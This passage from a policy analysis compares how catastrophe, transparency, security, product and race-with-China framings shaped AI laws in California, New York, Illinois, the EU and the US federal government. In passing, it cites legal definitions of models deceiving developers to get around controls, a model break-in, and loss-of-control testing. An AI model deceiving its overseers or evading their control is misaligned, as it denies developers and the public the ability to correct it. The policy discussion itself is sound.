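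The two bills also define an incident differently. SB 1047 counted a model's "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell outside SB 1047's definition, but could argue this more easily under SB 53 because nobody has reported any injuries.

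### Whether the new description won the signature

Wiener added a transparency frame to SB 53 but kept the catastrophe frame, so the new frame may not explain the governor's change of mind. The law's title and findings make transparency its stated purpose, but it still describes AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. Its findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, while the findings of SB 1047 mentioned weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

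Newsom's stated objections don't explain the difference well either. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test, so it depends on size at least as much as the bill he vetoed. If the size threshold had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53 also doesn't distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses. It does state that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require more legislation, and it meets his demand for evidence by citing the expert report. These concessions are modest compared with the duties that SB 53 dropped.

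The California legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53 by wide margins. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes on SB 1047 as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. For SB 53, LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29–8, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 Assembly members in favour. SB 53 did better in the Assembly, but SB 1047 would also have become law if the governor had signed it.

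Newsom had reasons to prefer SB 53 regardless of how it was framed. It drew on the work of his own experts and placed a lighter burden on an industry he had described as vital to the state. According to the bill's findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so its central requirement would change little for them. He could also present it as an achievement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called the law a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

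The threat of federal preemption may have encouraged California lawmakers to write a narrower bill. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* notes that the expert report appeared while Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A short list of disclosure duties is harder to attack as a burden on a national industry, and SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an approved federal equivalent. But the debate in Congress came after the veto of SB 1047, so it can't explain why that bill failed.

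The best evidence that the bills' duties mattered more than their framing is that Wiener offered almost the same reassurance for both. In 2024 he said SB 1047 would codify what companies had already promised, and SB 53's findings include much the same point about existing industry practice. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a ban on dangerous releases, and signed SB 53, which left the ban out. The transparency framing probably still helped, because Newsom needed a way to explain how SB 53 differed from the bill he had rejected, but it seems less likely that he would have signed SB 1047's duties under a new title.

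### New York replaces its own law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history, except that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it before replacing its contents. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) dates its passage to 12 June 2025 and her signature to 19 December. Like SB 1047, the version that passed in June prohibited large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

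Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She agreed on amendments with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaces the original provisions with most of California's, often word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

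New York kept some stricter rules. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts and paying its share of the office's costs. This is a little like a licence, except that the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

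In both states, the legislature passed a bill with a limit on dangerous models and the governor kept that limit from taking effect. Newsom objected to the scope of the rules and Hochul to their vagueness. Neither said that talk of catastrophe was the problem, which again suggests that the duties were harder to accept than the framing of AI risk as catastrophic.

### Illinois brings back the audit

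Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as the third state law built on the same template. The table shows what happened to the main provisions in New York and Illinois.

| Provision | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | As in SB 53, for models with a connection to New York | As in SB 53 |
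| Safety plan | As in SB 53, in more detail | As in SB 53, from 2028 |
| Limit on dangerous models, shutdown duty | Neither | Neither |
| Audits | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | The same |
| Whistleblowers | No separate protection | Anonymous internal channels and a ban on retaliation |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same |

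The Illinois sponsors talked about catastrophe. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen called for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Representative Daniel Didech insisted that the dangers were not theoretical and, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a water utility. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) emphasized disclosure more. The bill passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

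The catastrophe frame therefore didn't prevent a unanimous House vote when the bill's duties were close to California's and the leading AI companies supported it. OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315 throughout. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but both bills required annual audits, so the audits alone probably weren't the reason for its opposition. It may also have had less to lose from such a bill by 2026, when two other states already had similar laws.

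TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the audits. Its representative said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Didech replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work. Legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications, delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue.

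The audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are narrower than those in SB 1047. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has published the required documents and substantially complied with them. An auditor under SB 1047 would also have checked whether the developer had taken reasonable care and held back dangerous models. California's Attorney General could have demanded the full report, whereas the Illinois act provides for a redacted version. Under the Illinois act, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result.

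Suppose a company's plan promises to test whether a model can help people make biological weapons and to add safeguards "where practical". The tests show that the model gives expert help, but the company decides that safeguards are impractical and releases the model. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its plan. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to ask whether the release posed an unreasonable risk.

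### A ceiling or a first step

Some people see disclosure laws as a substitute for stronger rules, because legislators can claim to have dealt with the problem and companies can argue that they already comply. New York is the best evidence for this view, because California's law gave Hochul a finished text to replace a stricter one. She might have cut back the New York bill anyway, but it was easier with a model that a large state had already accepted. SB 53 and SB 315 also prevent local governments from adding their own rules on the subject. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, so their common rules may become the standard for everyone.

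Others expect disclosure laws to lead to further requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from transparency to verification. That order is practical because an auditor needs a written plan to check. The Secure AI Project, one of three sponsors of SB 53 named in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, later backed the audits in Illinois.

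The return of audits is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. Didech introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. It already required yearly audits, so he didn't get the idea from the California law. He also proposed audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined rules for frontier developers with rules for chatbots and children. He seems to have wanted the audits first and tried more than one description of the problem they would solve. The California law may still have made his bill easier to pass.

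California legislators have also considered audits and certification. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let approved private organizations certify AI models and give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 could make auditors more trustworthy and so make it easier to require audits later. SB 813 could have the opposite effect, because it would tie outside checks to protection from liability, and a company might find it cheaper to get certified than to take the care a court would otherwise expect.

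So far the laws have moved from disclosure towards checking what companies disclose, and none of the three states has restored the limit on releasing dangerous models. That makes it more convincing that disclosure is a first step towards audits than towards limits on what companies may do. The Illinois audits don't begin until January 2028, so the industry and Congress have more than a year in which the industry could seek a further delay or Congress could override the audit requirement.

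## How naming the problem decides which institution takes charge

Political scientists call an institution with authority over an issue a venue, and many think the way a problem is publicly described helps decide which venue gets it. In AI, New York put its office for overseeing frontier developers inside a financial regulator, and in October 2026 President Trump put the head of American intelligence in charge of the federal government's AI task force. Each venue has its own staff, methods and habits of secrecy, so it can affect policy long after people have forgotten the description. But officials may also choose a description because it suits the institution they already have in mind.

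### How nuclear power lost its protected venue

The standard case is American nuclear power, which Baumgartner and Jones (1991) studied in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*. They argued that an issue's public image helps keep a particular institution in charge of it. In the 1950s, most Americans who thought about nuclear power saw it as progress. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, controlled it along with a joint committee of Congress that had unusually strong powers. Because nuclear power had such a good image, leaving it to its supporters seemed sensible, and critics had few other institutions to appeal to.

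Baumgartner and Jones tracked nuclear power's public image by sorting the titles of magazine articles according to whether they were favourable. Coverage became mostly critical around the end of the 1960s, about a decade before the accident at Three Mile Island. As people came to see reactors as a danger, more institutions sought a role in overseeing them. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to take proper account of the environmental effects of new plants. Congressional committees other than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held their own hearings, and some states set their own conditions. Congress replaced the commission in 1974, giving regulation and promotion to separate agencies, and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

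This kind of change can reinforce itself. Opponents who lose before a regulator friendly to the industry go to court and win a delay. The dispute makes the technology look more dangerous, which gives another committee a reason to hold hearings. Those hearings bring in new critics. Each institution can also add rules and costs. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

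Those cancellations also had economic causes. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, interest rates rose, and many reactors went far over budget. Orders would probably have fallen even under the old commission. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a new image can spread authority to new institutions than that the new image ended reactor construction.

No single institution has controlled AI the way the commission and its committee controlled nuclear power, so a new image of AI is more likely to shift influence among existing institutions than to break up a monopoly. Influence can also shift from open institutions to closed ones.

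### How a problem becomes a matter of security

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) described one way that this happens in *Security*, and called it securitisation. It has four steps.

1. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as a state, a nation or humanity.
2. The speaker argues that ordinary procedures are too slow or too weak to deal with it.
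3. An audience whose consent matters accepts this.
4. The government takes measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as acting in secret or bypassing the legislature.

Declaring a problem a threat is not enough to have it treated as one, because the audience may reject the claim. The theory is about how people treat a problem, not whether the threat is real. The theorists usually preferred to keep problems in ordinary politics, where people can object and bargain, but accepted that emergencies sometimes require going beyond it.

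By this standard, the warnings of September 2026 only partly succeeded. Some lawmakers agreed that the matter was urgent, but Trump, who could have ordered emergency measures, rejected the warnings. Even so, his officials treated AI as a threat to the country. According to the Mint commentary *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, the head of the new task force must plan responses to "SI-enabled threats", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI.

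The existential-risk frame and a national security frame can lead to different policies because they involve different victims and culprits. The company training the most powerful model is a source of the danger if the threat is AI harming humanity, but it may be a victim, or a partner that the government wants to keep strong, if the threat is foreign hackers harming the United States. A campaigner may therefore persuade officials that AI is dangerous without persuading them about who is responsible for the danger.

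### How the EU came to treat AI as a product

The European Commission treated AI as a product. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act adapted the law that the EU already used for machinery, toys and medical devices. Under this kind of law, manufacturers must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and authorities can remove unsafe products from the market.

The EU AI Act sorts AI by its intended purpose. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk uses. For certain other uses, such as chatbots, it requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and it leaves most remaining uses alone. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so a company that sells a program for scoring job interviews must manage risks, check its data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The company then carries out a conformity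 assessment, a documented check that the program meets these requirements, and puts the CE mark on it, the same mark that toymakers put on toys. Companies can do this assessment themselves for most uses on the high-risk list, including recruitment.

The requirements are broad, and private European standards bodies have to turn them into technical detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement. This works well for the strength of a lift cable but less well for discrimination, since deciding how large a gap between groups is acceptable is not really an engineering question. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the draft would leave choices about people's rights to bodies with little experience of rights. Legislators later required public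 bodies and some companies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025.

#### Models without a purpose

The 2021 proposal came out 19 months before ChatGPT, and general-purpose models fitted it badly. A model that can write a poem, rank job applicants or explain a chemical reaction has no single intended purpose, so nobody could put it in a risk class. One answer was to regulate only the company that adapted the model for a high-risk use. But a small recruitment firm can't inspect a large developer's training data, or change the model much if it finds a fault.

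Legislators therefore wrote separate rules for these models. Every developer must document its models, give information to the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A new AI Office within the Commission supervises these developers, while national authorities handle most other AI products.

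The Act addresses large-scale dangers such as loss of control mainly through these added rules. The product frame shaped the original law, but legislators still added a different kind of rule when the technology no longer fit that frame.

The EU's legal powers may have shaped its framing of AI risk more than that framing shaped the AI Act. The EU has broad authority to set common rules for its internal market, but its treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Act accordingly exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. If the Commission had described AI mainly as a security threat, it would have had a weaker claim to regulate it. Describing AI as a product safety issue let the Commission act, using tools its staff already knew.

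### Two safety institutes get new names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, to test advanced models and study their risks. Both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The table compares what officials said each body was for.

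| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, plus social harms such as bias, privacy violations and damage to democracy | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| United States | Testing models, plus guidance on discrimination, privacy, transparency and AI-generated content | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; study of foreign AI systems; resistance to foreign rules on American companies |

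In Britain, the change shifted attention mainly from bias to crime. The institute set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to work on criminal misuse. The government's announcement didn't emphasise loss of control, but the institute kept researching it, and in July 2025 launched a fund for work on keeping AI systems under human control. It also continued to study social questions such as persuasion.

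The British institute's new name mostly described work it was already doing. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the explicit exclusion of bias was new, so after the renaming a researcher who wanted to study discrimination in hiring software would have had a weaker case for doing it there.

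In the United States the policy clearly changed before the name. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In March *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name in June, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new name therefore confirmed that fairness and rights had been dropped, but the testing for weapons and cyberattacks began before both the renaming and Trump's return to office, since in November 2024 the institute had set up a group with defence and intelligence agencies to test models.

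The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, described the centre as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money.

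### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits changed their names too, and each host's priorities are easy to see in them.

| Summit | Title | Subjects that gained or lost a place |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control dominated; civil rights and democracy had a small place |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Innovation and inclusion joined safety |
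| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment, jobs, energy use and public-interest AI gained; catastrophic risk lost |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Economic development and access to AI gained; safety was one of seven themes |

The summits' titles are a poor guide to what governments and companies agreed. At Seoul, whose title didn't mention safety, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to stop work on a model if they couldn't keep those risks below agreed limits. These promises were more specific than any that companies had made at Bletchley, the summit named after safety. The international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley also continued after the summits' titles changed.

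The hosts' broader agenda lost them some support at the Paris summit. Britain declined to sign the final statement, partly because it thought the text dealt too little with national security, and renamed its own institute three days later. The United States also declined to sign. Since the host chooses both a summit's title and its agenda, a new title probably reflects a decision the host has already made.

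### "Super intelligence" and the intelligence chief

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. He had promoted the change at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

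The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, gives SI the same legal meaning that AI already had. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations or contracts. Because the two names refer to the same systems in law, they are as close to an equivalence frame as real politics is likely to get. But to many readers they mean different things. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and people who warn of extinction use the word often. The order applies the word to current technology and describes only the benefits.

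Hindustan Times reports that the new name was meant to improve the public's view of AI, and mentions a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. The name might reassure people, or it might make a chatbot sound more dangerous than it is. An inexpensive framing experiment could test this.

In one clause, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI that reflects the abilities of the newest systems, along with amendments to existing statutes. If Congress replaced "AI" in those statutes with a term that covered only the most capable models, some current rules might no longer apply to a simple program that scores job applicants. The proposal could also keep the present definition, which would change little except the wording.

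#### Who runs the new force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. This put an intelligence official in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Clayton had recently called AI a "national security issue" and argued against a pause because other countries would continue (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

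Some of the force's leaders come from outside the security agencies. Emil Michael is a senior defence official, but Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the force as a coordinator that answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, not as a conventional regulator.

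The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force asked the president's science advisers for a study of three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Jobs, discrimination, privacy and children are not on the list, though part of "accountability" might touch on them. The list does include loss of control, even though Trump dismisses warnings of AI catastrophe.

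Michael, a defence official, will build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. Putting a defence official in charge makes sense if a test model breaks into a company's network, but the system may not be set up to catch a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself. A consumer agency would seem a more natural place to report that.

Members of the White House AI task force also describe AI in more than one way. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor discusses outside security audits and existing product-liability law, which treats an AI company much like any other manufacturer. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from hostile states, international criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super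 Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

#### A new name for an older policy

Federal officials were treating AI as a security problem well before they called it super intelligence. In the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump wrote that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". By late August, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had a key role in a voluntary programme for testing models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

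The force was new, but Trump probably didn't create it because of the word. He announced it after a summer of AI break-ins and a month of warnings from inside the industry. An Associated Press account in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, places his policy changes after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Trump could have given Clayton the same job leading an "AI Force". The choice of Clayton probably matters more than the name, because Clayton can decide whom the force consults and what it keeps secret.

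On 3 December the force met six companies that had signed September's voluntary accord on internal controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. These commitments are more definite than the promises in the accord, but missing a deadline would not break any law.

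### What a security frame gains and costs

Supporters of a security frame hope it will bring money, access to models and urgency. There is little evidence that it brings money. The American and British governments both now describe the main job of testing in terms of security, but the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The British institute was also well funded when its name still contained the word "safety", while the American centre has not been well funded under any of its three names. The difference seems to come from how much each government wanted to spend.

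A stronger argument for the security label is that it could improve access to experts and models. Testing a model for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks requires experts who know what a real attack involves, and many of them work for security agencies with classified information. Companies may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to people who are used to keeping secrets. But OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give both institutes early access to models, when the institutes still focused on safety, so the security label wasn't necessary to get that access.

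The force held its first official meeting 11 days after Trump announced it, and within another seven weeks it had agreed dates with the companies. This speed may be due more to the break-ins than to how they were framed, though the response would probably have been slower if they had been framed as ordinary software faults.

Secrecy is the clearest drawback. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a federal framework for advanced models as a de facto licensing system. In mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. An unpublished licensing system is close to what Buzan and his colleagues meant by an exceptional measure, since developers may have to satisfy rules that voters and most of their representatives haven't seen. A government has good reasons to hide attack instructions or the details of an unrepaired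 weakness, but much less reason to hide which companies a rule applies to.

The testing centre's silence is weaker evidence against the frame. In August, before Trump renamed the technology or set up the force, Congress was already asking why the centre had stopped publishing. The centre had also lost staff and two directors in a few months, so it may have had trouble finishing reports as well as getting permission to publish them.

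In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Kristoffersen (2026) argues that the word "cybersecurity" can take the place of reasoning about who should control frontier AI. For example, a cyberattack might justify a duty to report break-ins, but it doesn't by itself show that an intelligence agency should receive the reports or that states should have no say.

The other main drawback is neglect of civil harms. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties institute, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael on the force presents model safety as a security matter and makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights secondary. His complaint fits the subjects that the British and American institutes dropped in 2025 and the three that the force chose for its study.

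That neglect may have causes other than a security frame. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a paper by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. The paper notes that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly deal with catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Those proposals come from companies rather than intelligence agencies. The Trump administration also objected to work on AI fairness for political reasons, and would probably have cut it whatever it was called.

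Governments can limit the neglect of civil harms by leaving them to institutions that already have authority over them. Britain's equality and data protection regulators kept their powers when the AI institute stopped working on bias, and an American who loses a job because of a discriminatory program can still sue under civil rights law. But those institutions may lack the access and expertise to examine an advanced model, so bias may be examined less thoroughly once a testing institute drops it, even if no law changes.

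## What framing AI as a race with China does to policy

A politician can agree that AI is dangerous and still oppose slowing it down, because a rival might be more dangerous if it took the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this argument against a moratorium in September 2026. He accepted that "AI is serious" but, as WYSO reported, warned that "we will lose our edge to China". His argument depends on four claims that people who use the race frame rarely separate.

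- **There is a contest.** The United States and China are both trying to lead in AI, and one country's gain is the other's loss.
- **The contest has a finish line.** At some point one country will have won.
- **The winner gains a lasting advantage.** The loser can't catch up afterwards.
- **Safety rules slow the runner.** A country that regulates its developers falls behind one that doesn't.

Someone who accepts only the first claim has a much weaker case against safety rules, because a country could fall behind for a year and then catch up.

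### How well the four claims hold up

The first claim has the best support. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, describes the Chinese state as treating AI as a strategic capability and pushing local governments, banks and companies to develop it. Critics mostly question what China is racing towards. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The strategy concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. But a government could leave its most ambitious projects out of its public plans, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

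Whether the race has a finish line is more doubtful. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, predicted many overlapping races instead of one between two countries. It compared AI to the combustion engine and electricity, and nobody won the race to electrify. This matters for safety because a nearby finish line makes it more tempting to cut corners. In the mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (2019), the outcome depends heavily on how long it takes to reach AI supremacy.

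In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the claim that an advantage in AI would last. He argues that AI capabilities spread quickly because AI is software, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. People who expect a decisive lead can reply that an AI able to speed up AI research might turn a lead of months into a permanent one. Measurements from 2024 and early 2025 can't settle this, because AI systems did little AI research then.

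Whether a safety rule slows AI development depends on the rule. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, but as he notes, much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and a limit on pollution is not much like a test of an AI model. A moratorium slows development by definition, while requiring a company to publish a safety plan it has already written barely slows it. The race argument is therefore much stronger against the moratorium Johnson had in mind than against a disclosure law such as California's SB 53.

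### From a warning in 2018 to opposite policies

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early warning that talking about an AI race carries risks separate from those of an actual race, which include corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. It also looked for descriptions of AI that would encourage cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that describing AI as an arms race misreads its risks and creates new ones.

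The frame was already popular. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four descriptions of AI. Competition was the most common, ahead of killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Companies had also used the frame to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. Transformer reported that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill, though his main stated objections were different.

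Presidents Biden and Trump both treated AI as a race with China, but used that framing to justify different policies. In October 2022 Biden restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer reports that some of his officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whichever country built it first would dominate permanently. If they were right, it makes sense to deny China the chips. Trump's adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also says that America wins by sharing its technology.

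Framing AI as a race with China can justify either withholding chips or selling them, so the frame doesn't determine policy by itself. How policymakers define winning matters more. Biden's officials defined it as reaching AGI first, while Sacks defined it as market share.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, made the frame official. Its title is "Winning the Race", and its first sentence says that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan compares this to the space race and says that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The table groups some of the plan's recommendations by purpose.

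| Purpose | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Speed up American developers | Revise or repeal federal rules that hinder AI; consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money; review earlier consumer-protection investigations |
| Hold back or watch China | Explore location checks on advanced chips; add export controls on parts for chipmaking machines; gather intelligence on foreign AI projects |
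| Guard against attack | Set standards for high-security data centres; share information about threats to AI systems |
| Prevent catastrophic misuse | Test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks; make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers |
| No obvious link to China | Delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk |

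The plan is less hostile to safety than its opening suggests. Its rule on synthetic DNA would be compulsory for American institutions, and the plan asks for enforcement instead of relying on laboratories to vouch for themselves. Trump's officials mostly kept the work on weapons and cut the work on bias, as they did at the renamed testing institute. The last row of the table suggests that they also used the race to promote aims they held for other reasons. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington people can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. OpenAI's submission to the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

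Defenders of the race frame can point to the second and third rows. Export controls are hard to justify if AI is only a faulty product or a threat to jobs, because neither gives a reason to keep chips from China. The race frame gives one, and it appeals to both parties. At a June 2025 hearing described in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, the committee's senior Democrat warned of an "all-out push" by China to dominate AGI, and a Republican called AI "the new Cold War". Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, found the same agreement at a Senate hearing a year later.

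There is less evidence that the race framing has improved security at AI laboratories. The plan's standards for high-security data centres are for military and intelligence use, so a company that trains a frontier model elsewhere would not have to meet them. People who agree that there is a race can also still disagree about exports, as Nvidia's position shows.

Critics can point to decisions that openly put speed ahead of safety. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of systems because "speed wins". He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose aims don't quite match those of the people using it.

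### How the frame can make itself true

People who believe they are in a race may behave in ways that create one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) helps explain how, using a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams can also stand for countries.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

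Suppose two teams are racing, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time, nothing goes wrong and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If the first team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The second team's expected payoff falls to about 0.41, so it has a reason to cut its own safety, and the first team then has a reason to cut further.

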